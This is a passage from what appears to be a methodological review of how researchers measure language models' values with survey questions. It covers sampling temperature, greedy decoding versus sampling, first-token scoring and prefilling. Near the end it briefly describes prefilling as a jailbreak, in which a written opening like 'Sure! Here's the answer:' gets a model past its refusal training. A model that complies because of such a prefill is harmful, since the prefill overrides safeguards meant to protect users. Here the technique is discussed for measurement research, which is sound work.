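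Raising the temperature made Qwen's answers more varied but no closer to the human ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues scored each model by the number of human patterns it reproduced minus the number it reversed, and Qwen's score fell from 4 to 1.

The study's OpenAI model could run only at the default temperature, yet its effective number of options for the Chilean persona showed a statistically significant difference of 0.135 between the two conditions. If both conditions used the default, temperature cannot have caused the difference. Other small effects in the study may therefore not come from temperature either, including DeepSeek R1's change of 0.13 for the same persona.

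Lee and Wang also measured how temperature affects relationships between scores. They gave models the answers of 40 real people to one questionnaire, had the models answer a second questionnaire as those people, and compared the correlation between the two questionnaires with the correlation in human data. Raising the temperature 0.4 above each model's default increased the average error in all three models, for example from 0.254 to 0.363 in Llama 3.1 70B. Extra randomness could weaken the simulated correlations even if the average answers stayed the same.

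### Broken answer formats

High temperatures can make answers unusable before they make them varied. Bhattacharyya and colleagues required each rating in JSON, a structured text format. At temperature 2, most models wrote incoherent replies. At 1.5, the open-weight models broke the format so often that the researchers lost over 70% of the answers. The main comparison used a temperature of 1 for those models. In a separate test of Mistral 7B at temperatures from 0.2 to 2, replies strayed further from the format as the temperature rose, but the usable ratings hardly changed.

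The number of competing tokens explains how both can happen. A rating competes with only a handful of other tokens, but a bracket or quotation mark competes with the whole vocabulary. Suppose the correct formatting token has a probability of 99.9% at temperature 1, and 32,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. Raising the temperature makes every one of those other tokens more likely, so the correct token falls to 76% at temperature 1.5 and 15% at 2. A reply that needs five such tokens would keep its format only 25% of the time at 1.5. Real probabilities are not so evenly spread, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. Top-k sampling with $k = 50$ would remove nearly all of the competing tokens and cut the failure rate per token at 1.5 from 24% to 0.05%.

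How a researcher treats invalid answers can then matter more than the temperature. At temperature 1.5, the valid answers to the invented item average 2.96, which is 0.14 below the score at temperature 1. If 70% of replies are invalid and the researcher drops them, the score is still 2.96. If the researcher splits them evenly across the four options, the score falls to 2.64, and most of the apparent effect of temperature comes from the extraction rule. Dropping invalid replies is safe only if they would have divided among the options as the valid ones did. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou tested small models at temperatures up to 2 and did not report a rate of invalid answers, so their trends could partly reflect this problem.

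### Which models accept a temperature setting

Researchers can no longer run such a sweep on several recent models. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, Amazon's documentation for an Anthropic model released in September 2026, requires temperature to be 1.0 or unset and top-p to be 0.99 or unset, and does not allow top-k. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* sets nearly the same limits for the version released in June, and states that users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. Even a one-digit answer from that model may therefore follow a long hidden text, in which case the simple formula does not apply.

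Older Claude models allow more control over sampling settings. AWS's *Request and Response* says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 accept either a temperature or a top-p value, but not both. Anthropic warns that a request to Sonnet 4.5 that sets both will fail.

OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k and that the settings "will be ignored". OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, gives the same notice for Claude Opus 4.7. A temperature sweep from 0 to 1 on either model would draw every answer from the same distribution, with no error to alert the researcher. The scores would differ only by chance, and the researcher could mistake that for evidence that the model's values are robust to temperature.

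Similar variance between runs at the lowest and highest temperature settings, as the Q-sort study found with GPT-5.1, is a warning sign, though not proof, that the setting isn't being applied. Researchers can avoid this problem by running open-weight models on their own machines, but results from Llama or Mistral are only indirect evidence of how temperature affects models that can't be tested this way.

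## The most common answer and the full response distribution

Once the model, prompt and temperature are fixed, a researcher still has to choose what to report from the response distribution. Most studies report the most common answer, the winner of a vote over a few samples, the answer from greedy decoding, or the mean. All four lead to the same conclusion when a model almost always gives the same answer, but they can lead to opposite conclusions when its answers are split.

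### Four summaries of the same answers

The most common answer depends on all the texts that lead to each option, whereas greedy decoding follows only one. In the earlier example, the model agrees when it opens with tradition (40% of replies) and disagrees when it opens with freedom or fairness (30% each). Its most common answer is therefore "disagree", at 60%, but greedy decoding always produces "agree" because tradition is the most likely opening.

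Greedy decoding may not find the most likely text. If the first word is "tradition" with probability 0.4 and "freedom" with probability 0.30, greedy decoding picks "tradition". But if the model has five equally likely ways to continue after "tradition" and only one after "freedom", each text about tradition has a probability of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, while the text about freedom has a probability of 0.30. Searching harder for the most likely text doesn't help much. Eikema and Aziz (2020) found in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that a translation model's most likely output can have so little probability that it is "essentially arbitrary".

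A majority vote avoids this problem by counting together different texts that reach the same answer. The method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) samples several lines of reasoning and returns the most common answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. With enough samples, a vote on the tradition example would return "disagree".

With few samples, the vote is unreliable. If a model agrees with an item in 55% of runs, the chance that at least three of five samples agree is

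$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.55^k\,0.45^{5-k} = 0.337 + 0.206 + 0.050 = 0.593$$

When a model's answers to an item split 55 to 45, a five-sample vote finds the true modal answer only 59% of the time. A vote of 101 samples finds it 84% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 270 samples. For an item split 51 to 49, reaching 95% takes nearly 6,800.

The number of samples also changes what the vote measures. Across many items that each split 55 to 45, single answers agree 55% of the time, votes of five samples agree 59% of the time, and votes of 101 samples agree 84% of the time. Two studies that use different numbers of samples per vote can therefore report different scores for the same model, even with enough items to make chance negligible.

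| Item | Runs that agree | Modal answer | Greedy answer | Chance that a vote of five finds the modal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-token answer | 51% | Agree | Agree | 52% |
| One-token answer | 55% | Agree | Agree | 59% |
| One-token answer | 99% | Agree | Agree | Over 99.9% |
| Tradition example | 40% | Disagree | Agree | 68% |

The modal answer does not show how strong a tendency is. Splits of 51 to 49 and 99 to 1 have the same mode, while the nearly identical splits of 51 to 49 and 49 to 51 have opposite modes. The mean preserves this information for two-option items, but on longer scales it does not show the shape of the distribution. A model that answers 1 half the time and 4 half the time has a mean of 2.5, and so does a model that answers 2 and 3 equally often. Taking a mean also treats the steps between options as equal, and the result cannot be interpreted when the options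 have no order.

Readers can use a published full distribution to work out the mode, the mean and the likely result of any vote among sampled answers. If the model reasons before answering, they can't work out which answer greedy decoding would give, because that answer depends on the reasoning that comes before it.

### Libovický's comparison of greedy decoding and sampling

Libovický tested how much the choice matters when researchers compare models with people. Four fairly small models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, EuroLLM 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B) answered the 143 World Values Survey items in English, German and Czech. In one version they gave only a number, and in the other they wrote a step-by-step justification first. Libovický ran both versions with greedy decoding and with nucleus sampling (top-p 0.9, temperature 0.7), and compared the answers with survey data from the United States, Britain,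 Czechia, Germany, Iran and China.

Two of the three metrics treat each question separately. The *mean squared difference* rescales answers to run from 0 to 1, squares the gap between the model's score and the human average, and averages over questions. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares whole distributions. From a model's distribution $P$ to a population's distribution $H$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,H) = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{H(a)}$$

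Both metrics are zero for a perfect match. The third metric, the self-correlation distance, concerns the relationships between answers and comes up below. These are the results for English prompts and American respondents:

| Model | Answer format | Squared difference, greedy | Squared difference, sampled | KL divergence, greedy | KL divergence, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Number only | 0.098 | 0.073 | 1.71 | 2.99 |
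| Llama 3 | Reasoning first | 0.088 | 0.059 | 1.68 | 1.47 |
| Mistral | Number only | 0.094 | 0.041 | 1.80 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | Reasoning first | 0.188 | 0.022 | 1.95 | 0.26 |
| EuroLLM | Number only | 0.165 | 0.059 | 1.91 | 0.72 |
| EuroLLM | Reasoning first | 0.130 | 0.125 | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Qwen | Number only | 0.082 | 0.074 | 1.66 | 1.27 |
| Qwen | Reasoning first | 0.199 | 0.062 | 1.60 | 1.13 |

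Greedy decoding gives a larger squared difference than sampling in all eight rows. For scale, the squared difference between the American and British populations is 0.009, and the largest between any two of the six countries is 0.069, for Germany and Iran. With reasoning, Mistral therefore looks about as close to Americans as another Western country does when its answers are sampled, but much further from them than Iran does when its answers are decoded greedily.

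Libovický writes that KL divergence is often two to three times higher with sampling than with greedy decoding, but the paper's figures show higher greedy values in seven of the eight rows. The exception is Llama 3 with number-only answers, which is also an exception in German and Czech, where sampling roughly doubles its divergence. In German, sampled values are also higher for EuroLLM with reasoning and Qwen without it. The figures still support the paper's broader conclusion that greedy decoding usually makes models look less like people.

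Libovický recommends asking for reasoning, but the evidence for that is weaker. With sampling, asking for reasoning reduced the squared difference for three models but raised it from 0.059 to 0.125 for EuroLLM. The best setups also differ between the two metrics. Across all languages and countries, the correlation between the metrics is 0.832 for Mistral and 0.276 for Llama 3.

### How much of the greedy penalty is built in

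A single answer can't match the spread of a population's answers, however good the model is. Suppose that a human population answers the invented item with exactly the model's probabilities of 5%, 15%, 45% and 35%. Any measured distance between the population and the model then comes from how the researcher summarises the model's answers.

The table below adds a metric from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). It is based on the *Wasserstein distance*, the average number of scale steps that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Dividing this distance by the largest possible distance and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match.

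| What the researcher reports | Squared difference | KL divergence | Wasserstein similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full distribution (or its mean, for the squared difference) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The modal answer, 3 | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One sampled answer, on average | 0.077 | 1.16 | 0.71 |

The most common answer has almost no squared-difference penalty here, because it is close to the mean. If 55% of people chose one end of a scale and 45% chose the other, the penalty would be 0.20. Under KL divergence, the penalty for a single answer $a$ is $-\ln H(a)$, where $H(a)$ is the share of people who chose it. The penalty is 0.80 for a share of 45% and 1.61 for 20%.

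The greedy KL values in the experiment range from 1.60 to 1.95. Reporting a single answer could account for most of such a value on ten-point questions, where even the most popular answer may have a share of only 20%, but for much less of it on four-point questions. This calculation measures divergence from the model to the population, as *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) does. Libovický does not state the direction. In the opposite direction, a single answer gives an infinite divergence unless the researcher adds a little probability to the unused options.

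The penalty on the squared difference is harder to explain away. For Mistral with reasoning, the greedy answers are a root-mean-square distance of 0.43 from the American averages, and the sampled answers are 0.15 away. The two sets of answers must be at least 0.28 apart, or about 2.6 points on a ten-point scale. A lopsided distribution can have a gap that large between its mode and its mean, so the choice of summary alone could produce it. Greedy decoding could also have followed an unrepresentative line of reasoning, as in the tradition example. The average greedy penalty was 0.084 with reasoning and 0.048 without it, which fits that explanation, but EuroLLM showed the opposite pattern.

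When the questions are all asked in a single conversation, an unusual early answer can affect the later ones. Greedy decoding produces only one conversation per setup, while sampling many conversations averages over different early answers.

A researcher could separate these causes by scoring the most common answer to each question across the sampled runs the same way as the greedy answer. If both scored equally badly, the penalty would come from reducing a distribution to one answer. If the greedy answer scored worse, the difference would come from the path greedy decoding took. The paper does not include this comparison.

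### How many samples a comparison needs

Libovický tested how many samples the results for Llama 3 needed to stabilize. The squared difference needed about 100 samples to come within 0.005 of its final value, and KL divergence needed several hundred. The number was lower when the model reasoned before answering. The paper's abstract recommends "dozens of samples", but its conclusion recommends at least 100, which fits the results better.

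The need for so many samples follows from squaring. If a researcher averages $n$ independent runs before squaring, the expected squared difference on an item is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar{Y}-h)^2\bigr] = (\mu-h)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\mu$ is the model's true mean, $h$ is the human average and $\sigma^2$ is the run variance. Noise always increases the result, so averaging over more items doesn't remove the error. On a scale from 0 to 1, the invented item has a run variance of 0.077. A single sample therefore adds 0.077, which is more than the whole difference between Germany and Iran. Ten samples add 0.008, nearly the difference between the United States and Britain, and 100 add less than 0.001.

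KL divergence needs more samples because it depends on the probability of every option, including rare ones. Of the 15 earlier studies in Libovický's review that sampled answers, only four drew at least 100 samples. The other 11 may have underestimated how similar models are to people, although the size of the error depends on their metric and on how much the answers varied.

### Matching the summary to the claim

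Some claims are about what users receive. Most users see one sampled reply, so the share of users who get each answer follows the response distribution. If a million people gave the model the invented item at temperature 1, about 350,000 would get "strongly agree" and 50,000 "strongly disagree". Reporting only the modal answer leaves out both groups. But this argument holds only if the study's prompts and sampling settings resemble the product's. Few users type in survey questions, and Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether opinions measured by multiple choice also appear in ordinary conversation.

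Rare answers matter when one of them could do serious harm. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study the probability that a given query produces an unwanted behaviour. If that probability is $p_i$ for query $i$, the chance of at least one occurrence in $n$ queries is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

A behaviour with a probability of 0.1% per query is almost certain to occur within 10,000 queries. Greedy decoding would miss it if another answer was more likely at every step, a vote would almost certainly discard it, and it would barely change the mean. But a distribution estimated from 100 runs has only a 10% chance of including it, so detecting it reliably requires token probabilities or a very large number of runs. The argument also depends on rare responses being harmful, which is plausible for dangerous advice but not for an unusual survey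 answer.

The full distribution is also better for comparing models with human populations. Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 American opinion-poll questions to nine models. One of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically gave a single option a probability above 0.99. On contentious topics, its answers matched the most common views of liberals and moderates. Someone comparing only modal answers would have concluded that the model represented Democrats very well, even though it left out nearly all disagreement among them.

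That argument assumes that a model's answers should vary as much as a population's do. Santurkar and colleagues say that an exact match may not be desirable. Someone who wants to know whether a model is to the left of the average voter can use the mean and doesn't need the model to reproduce the voters' disagreements.

Greedy decoding is the right choice for studying a product that runs at temperature zero, because its users get the greedy answer even if it differs from the modal one. The researcher has to confirm that the product uses that setting and has to use the product's own prompt, because a different prompt can change the greedy answer. If a product returns the winner of a five-sample vote, the study should use five-sample votes too.

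Some researchers choose a low temperature as a compromise. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025), a study of cultural alignment, samples at temperature 0.3 and averages over repeated trials. It avoids greedy decoding because the single reply this produces can fail to answer the question or follow the format. Sampling at a low temperature may well reduce invalid answers, but the average describes the model only at that temperature. On the invented item, the average would be 3.28, whereas the modal answer is 3 and the mean at temperature 1 is 3.10.

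### Runs as survey respondents

The full distribution looks like poll results, so it is tempting to treat each run as a person. Libovický explicitly treats each conversation as comparable to one respondent. The justification comes from Andreas (2022), who argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model trained on many people's writing can imitate individual authors without having beliefs of its own.

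Andreas illustrated the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both. After training on 10,000 articles, each by one author, a small model wrote new articles that matched the three types 31%, 33% and 36% of the time. Different articles contradicted one another, but each was consistent with a single type of author.

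This supports the idea that one conversation can have a consistent point of view. It gives much less reason to expect points of view across conversations to occur in the same proportions as in a human population. The encyclopedia's model reproduced the mix of authors in its training data, but real training data is not a representative sample of any country, and later training can concentrate a model's answers, as text-davinci-003 shows.

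The spread between runs also varies too much from model to model to represent human disagreement. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition, compared the variability of each model's repeated answers at temperature 1 with the variability between people. The models' variability was 72% of the human level for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus. The researchers concluded that repeated sampling was a poor way to recover human variation and asked models to state the expected distribution instead.

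Describing a particular person to the model doesn't solve the problem. Suchecki and Florès calculated how much real people's answers varied after accounting for the 31 attributes in the persona descriptions. GPT-5-mini's repeated answers for the same persona had only 12% of that variance, ranging from 4.5% for life satisfaction to 31.5% for loyalty to leaders.

Even a perfect match in variance would leave a deeper problem. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) divides the variance of human answers $y$ into two parts:

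$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \text{person})\bigr] + \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \text{person}]\bigr)$$

The first term on the right side is the variation within each person, and the second is the stable difference between people. If half the people in one population always answer 1 and the other half always answer 4, while everyone in another population picks 1 or 4 at random each time, a single survey would give the same results for both. A researcher could tell the populations apart by asking the same people again, but a model's run has no person behind it to ask again.

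Relationships between answers are a better test of whether runs behave like people. For example, someone who wants religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across people for the survey data and across conversations for the models. The *self-correlation distance* measures how much the two resulting tables differ, by combining the squared differences between their entries.

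For English prompts, the models' distances from Americans ranged from 1.17 to 2.13. People in the other five countries were closer, at 0.78 to 0.95. Mistral with reasoning had the best squared difference in the experiment, 0.022, but a self-correlation distance of 1.62. Its answers were also more strongly correlated with each other than people's were, with an overall correlation strength of 2.80, compared with 1.66 for Americans. If a conversation contained one typical answer, it was too likely to contain the others that usually go with it.

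Llama 3 with number-only answers had a correlation strength of 0.90, weaker than the American figure, although Libovický writes that all the models have more rigid correlations than people. The model's distance from Chinese respondents was 0.93, within the range of distances between human populations. Chance may also account for some of the gap between models and people. With 100 conversations, two unrelated questions typically show a correlation of about 0.10 by chance, compared with about 0.02 for the 2,596 American respondents.

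The model's earlier answers were in its context, so the correlations may reflect consistency with those answers rather than a point of view. If each question were asked in a fresh conversation, the answers would be independent and every true correlation would be zero. Pairing the tenth answer to one question with the tenth answer to another would be arbitrary, so independent runs cannot be treated as respondents who each answer a whole survey.

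*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) also found, with a different design, that matching individual questions is not enough. It compared two ways of making a model answer like ten demographic groups, using 193 World Values Survey questions with 500 samples each. Fine-tuning models on text from each group brought them closer to the human answer distributions than describing the group in the prompt did. Prompting was slightly better at reproducing the correlations between questions, but neither method reproduced them well. The correlations were calculated across the average answers of the ten groups, so the study supports the general point but does not test whether runs behave like individuals.

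### Answer frequencies as degrees of belief

Another interpretation treats the spread as uncertainty within a single mind, so a model that agrees in 70% of runs may be 70% confident. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), a philosophical analysis, examines this inference for factual questions. Its main objection is that the frequencies depend on the temperature and top-p a user chooses, whereas a model's confidence, if it has any, should depend on the model itself.

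The analysis suggests sampling at temperature 1 without truncation, which is less arbitrary than other settings because it leaves the model's learned probabilities unchanged. This removes a source of distortion, but it doesn't explain why the frequency of an answer should equal the model's degree of belief in it, and the analysis finds no good argument that it does.

Someone who is 70% sure that a film won an award will usually say "yes" every time a friend asks, rather than seven times in ten. A model that behaved this way would show no spread in its answers despite its uncertainty.

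Value questions add a further difficulty because a model's answers can split even when it is not uncertain. In the tradition example, the split reflects only which consideration comes up first, but a model that was 40% confident in the statement could produce the same frequencies.

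## First-token probabilities and written answers

Estimating a response distribution from sampled replies can take hundreds of runs per item. First-token scoring takes one, because the model computes a probability for every possible first token before it writes anything. However, a reply doesn't always begin with its answer.

### Reading the labels

To score an item this way, a researcher keeps the option labels' probabilities at the first position of the reply, discards all the others, and divides each label's probability by the labels' total. For a label $\ell$ from the set of labels $L$, the score is

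$$\hat{p}(\ell) = \frac{P(\ell)}{\sum_{\ell' \in L} P(\ell')}$$

A study that needs a single answer takes the label with the highest score.

Suppose an item has two options, A for "agree" and B for "disagree", and that the model's first token has these probabilities:

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "I" | 0.60 |
| "As" | 0.25 |
| "This" | 0.13 |
| "A" | 0.014 |
| "B" | 0.006 |

Suppose a model's first token is "agree" with probability 0.014 and "disagree" with probability 0.006. Dividing each by their total, 0.02, gives 70% for "agree" and 30% for "disagree". This looks like a clear preference, but only one reply in fifty opens with either label. If the other replies disagree four times out of five and agree the rest of the time, the model agrees in only 0.014 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 21% of all replies.

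The total probability of the labels, $m$, limits how wrong the score can be. If every reply that begins with a label chooses that option, the true share of replies choosing option $\ell$ lies between $P(\ell)$ and $P(\ell) + (1 - m)$. In the example, the share that agrees could be anywhere from 1.4% to 99.4%. With $m = 0.99$, the range would be one percentage point wide. Readers can't tell how wide the range is from the rescaled scores alone, so a study should publish $m$ as well.

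The researcher also has to decide which token counts as the label. Many models have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space in front. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two on 15 open-weight models and found that the choice changed accuracy on multiple-choice tests by up to 11%. It also changed which model came first on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The version with the space did better, but value items have no correct answers, so accuracy can't show which token to use for them.

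Numbered options avoid this problem in Llama 3.1 8B, which always treats the space and the digit as separate tokens. They can create another problem on ten-point scales, because some models split "10" into "1" and "0". A first token of "1" could then be the start of either 1 or 10, which are at opposite ends of the scale.

*Survey Response Generation* points out a further problem when a provider returns only the most likely tokens. If the provider in the example returned only the top four tokens, B would be missing and the score would be 100% "agree".

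### Why the opening and the answer differ

The most common reason is that the model opens with a conversational phrase, such as "Sure" or "I believe the answer is". *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) measured how often the most likely first token was a valid label. On MMLU, the rate was 85.9% for Qwen 2 7B, 9.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and zero for two Gemma models, which always began with "The".

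The probability of a reply's opening may also be a poor guide to how the reply ends. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) examined replies to maths problems, which usually begin with words like "First" or "Let". In Qwen 2.5 7B, the most likely first token had an average probability of 0.653. Forcing the model to start with the twentieth most likely token, which was about 50,000 times less likely, lowered the share of correct answers only from 87.7% to 85.4%. Openings may matter more on value questions, where "As an AI" often leads to a refusal.

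First-token scoring can also record a preference when a model refuses to answer. A model that replies "I don't have personal opinions" still gives some probability to every answer label, and rescaling these small probabilities to sum to one makes them look like a preference. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, but first-token scoring still assigned it an answer to each one.

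A label can also be an ordinary word. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example "A possible answer could be C", which first-token scoring counts as choosing A. If half of the replies beginning with "A" in the table used it as an article, the 70% score for "agree" would fall to 0.007/0.013 = 54%.

Finally, a model may favour a label whatever option it stands for. Suppose the logit of a label is the sum of a term $u$ for the option's content and a term $b$ for the label itself. With option 1 labelled A and option 2 labelled B, the log-odds of option 1 are

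$$(u_1 - u_2) + (b_A - b_B)$$

Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the second bracket, so averaging the two log-odds cancels it and leaves only the effect of the content. If option 1 gets a probability of 70% when labeled A and 40% when labeled B, its log-odds are 0.85 and −0.41. They average 0.22, which corresponds to 55%, so most of the apparent preference in the first order was for the letter A.

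Label bias can account for much of a survey result. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as substitutes for survey respondents, cites earlier work in which correcting for the order and labelling of options moved models' answers towards an even split.

### How often the two methods disagreed

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured the disagreement between first-token probabilities and written answers. They took 414 questions about public issues from the opinion polls that Santurkar and colleagues had used and put them to six chat models: Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. They presented each question with its options in ten different orders.

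They also tested four instructions for the model. The loosest was to select one option. A stricter one was to give only a single letter, and the strictest was to start the answer with a single letter. The fourth included a made-up example that ended in "Answer: C".

For each prompt, the researchers compared the most probable label, including the label for "Refused", with the answer in the model's greedy reply. They labelled 2,070 replies by hand, trained a classifier on some of them to identify the answers, and tested it on the rest. The classifier was right 99% of the time, compared with 55% for a simple search for an option letter. The classifier's errors therefore explain very little of the disagreement between the most probable labels and the written answers.

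The answer indicated by first-token probabilities differed from the written answer in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B. This rate fell with model size, to 13.3% for the 70B version, and was generally lower for the Mistral models than for the Llama models. Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch for five of the six models but didn't eliminate it.

In five models, the example template produced more disagreement between first-token scores and written answers than the strictest instruction did. With Llama 2 70B, first-token scoring gave C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction, while the written answers were spread more evenly. The model had apparently copied the letter in the example. Replacing "C" with "A/B/C" shifted both the first tokens and the written answers towards A and B. An example meant only to show the format can therefore change a value score.

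Refusals explained much but not all of the disagreement. Llama 2 7B had the highest refusal rate, 51.4%, while the 70B version refused less than 10% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also used entropy to measure how consistent the answers were across the ten option orders, with zero meaning the same answer every time. Under the loosest instruction, Llama 2 7B scored 1.19 on first tokens and 0.41 on written answers. Some of the written answers' greater consistency may come from refusals, since a model that refuses an item in every order counts as perfectly consistent. Mixtral was less consistent in its written answers (0.68) than in its first tokens (0.52), and one of the Mistral models showed almost no difference.

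The mismatch rate is a limited measure of error in value scores because it compares only the top label with one greedy reply. A near-tie between two options therefore counts as much as a complete reversal. Disagreements can also cancel out in an average. On MMLU, the older Mistral model's two sets of answers differed on 15.1% of questions, but its accuracy was 52.0% from text and 51.2% from first tokens. A scale score could likewise look stable even if many of its item scores were wrong.

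### Robustness to changes in the question

A follow-up tested which method held up better when the question changed in ways that shouldn't matter. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, gave four models MMLU questions with typos, swapped words or reordered options. Reordering had the largest effect:

| Model | First token and text disagree | Entropy of first-token answers after reordering | Entropy of written answers after reordering |
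|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The researchers conclude that the advantage of written answers grows with the rate of disagreement. These figures only partly support this. Written answers have no advantage for Mistral and a clear one for the other three models, but the advantage is about the same size for those three (0.31 to 0.36) even though their disagreement rates are very different.

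The researchers also tried to repair first-token scoring. Llama 2 usually began with a space and Gemma with "Answer:", so they read the label one or two tokens later. This helped slightly, but written answers remained more robust. They also applied PriDe, which estimates and removes a model's bias towards each label. For the two models with disagreement above 50%, written answers still showed less label bias than the corrected first tokens. Correcting for label bias can't recover an answer that the model gives later in the reply.

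These results concern knowledge questions and models from 2023 and early 2024, and robust answers, like repeatable ones, can still be invalid.

First-token scoring, which ranks the answer labels by probability, was a practical way to get answers from early models such as GPT-3. Wang and colleagues explain that these models followed instructions poorly and that their written continuations were often impossible to interpret as answers. Training later models to converse made their text easier to interpret but their first tokens less informative.

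### The case for token probabilities

Token probabilities have no sampling noise. If a model chooses an option 10% of the time, a researcher who counts replies needs 900 of them to reduce the standard error to one percentage point. Reading the probability takes a single token and also reveals options too rare to appear in any sample of practical size.

*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), which studies quality ratings of academic work, treats token probabilities as a good approximation of how often each rating would appear over many identical queries. It warns, however, that the first token may belong to a preliminary comment instead of the rating. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) says that using probabilities made a World Values Survey evaluation more reproducible and more sensitive to the spread of answers. That evaluation avoided the ambiguity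 of single letters by scoring the full text of each option, so its success isn't direct evidence for first-token scoring.

The ranking of answer labels by first-token probability can be informative even when the model rarely starts its reply with a label. Llama 3.1 8B had a valid label as its most likely first token on only 9.5% of MMLU questions, yet its highest-ranked label was correct 63.1% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Gemma 2 9B's highest-ranked label, by contrast, was correct only 33.9% of the time, although the model reached 72.1% when Cappelletti and colleagues wrote the beginning of its reply. When label probabilities are low, the ranking may therefore still be useful, but researchers have to check it against written answers.

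### Writing the start of the reply

*Prefilling* means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue from there. After "My answer is:", a label is a natural next token. Prefilling is a stronger intervention than restricting the model's vocabulary to the labels. For one-token answers, restriction produces the same distribution as discarding the other tokens and rescaling, so it solves the problem of missing labels but leaves the 70/30 score in the example unchanged.

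Cappelletti and colleagues tested prefilling on eight models and 14 multiple-choice tests. Their standard prefix was "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The table gives results with and without the prefix for five of the models, including accuracy on Moral Stories, a test of moral decision-making.

| Model | Valid first tokens on MMLU | Accuracy on MMLU | Accuracy on Moral Stories |
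|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% → 99.3% | 63.1% → 68.4% | 87.0% → 93.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% → 99.2% | 33.9% → 72.1% | 85.9% → 87.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 0% → 56.4% | 45.9% → 52.4% | 77.5% → 64.3% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% → 61.9% | 65.1% → 66.0% | 78.0% → 80.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% → 41.2% | 76.4% → 79.7% | 83.4% → 93.2% |

Prefilling raised average accuracy for all eight models, by 1.8 to 25.9 points. It also seems to have reduced the use of labels as ordinary words. In Llama 3.1 8B's replies on MMLU, the number of different tokens that followed a valid label fell from about 42 to about 5, which suggests the model was using the letter in a fixed answer format.

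But prefilling didn't always produce a label. Phi-4's most likely next token on MMLU was still something other than a label more than half the time. On Social IQa, a test about social situations, prefilling lowered Ministral 8B's share of valid first tokens from 94.3% to 71.5%. Accuracy also fell in some cases, most clearly for Gemma 7B on Moral Stories.

The wording of the prefix affected accuracy most on Moral Stories, the test closest to value measurement. Across ten prefixes, from "I choose:" to long statements about careful reflection, the standard deviation of accuracy ranged from 2.8 to 9.0 points on Moral Stories but was below one point for every model on MMLU. Researchers who use prefilling to measure values should therefore vary the prefix as well as the question.

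### Whether a forced label is the model's own answer

Higher accuracy is a good reason to use prefilling on a knowledge test. On a value item, the researcher wants to know whether the prefilled label matches the answer the model would have given without prefilling. Cappelletti and colleagues found that prefilled labels were about as accurate as free written answers on most tests, but two methods can be equally accurate while getting different questions right.

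Prefilling measures $P(a \mid x, s)$, the probability of answer $a$ given the prompt $x$ and a reply that already begins with the prefix $s$. The ordinary response distribution, $P(a \mid x)$, covers every way the reply might begin. The two can differ greatly if the model would rarely have written $s$.

Suppose a model refuses to answer an item in 60% of its replies, agrees in 30% and disagrees in 10%. A prefix that removed the refusals and changed nothing else would give 75% "agree". That figure is correct for the replies that choose a side, but only three users in ten would see the model agree. The prefix may also make the model answer when it would otherwise have refused, and those answers needn't split three to one.

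This risk is inherent in prefilling, which first attracted attention in AI safety as an attack in which an opening such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" leads a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. A model trained not to take sides on abortion may well produce an answer letter after "My answer is:", but that letter would show how the model behaves when the prefill bypasses that training.

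Forcing a label is still useful for comparing models that refuse at different rates, much as human surveys often leave out a "don't know" option so that everyone has to choose. The result then describes a forced choice, so the study should also report how often each model refuses without the prefix that forces the label. Researchers can compare forced and free answers item by item to check whether the prefix changes more than the refusals.

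Forcing an immediate label also prevents the model from reasoning, which changed the answers of the small models in Libovický's experiment. The problem is more serious for models that normally reason before every answer.

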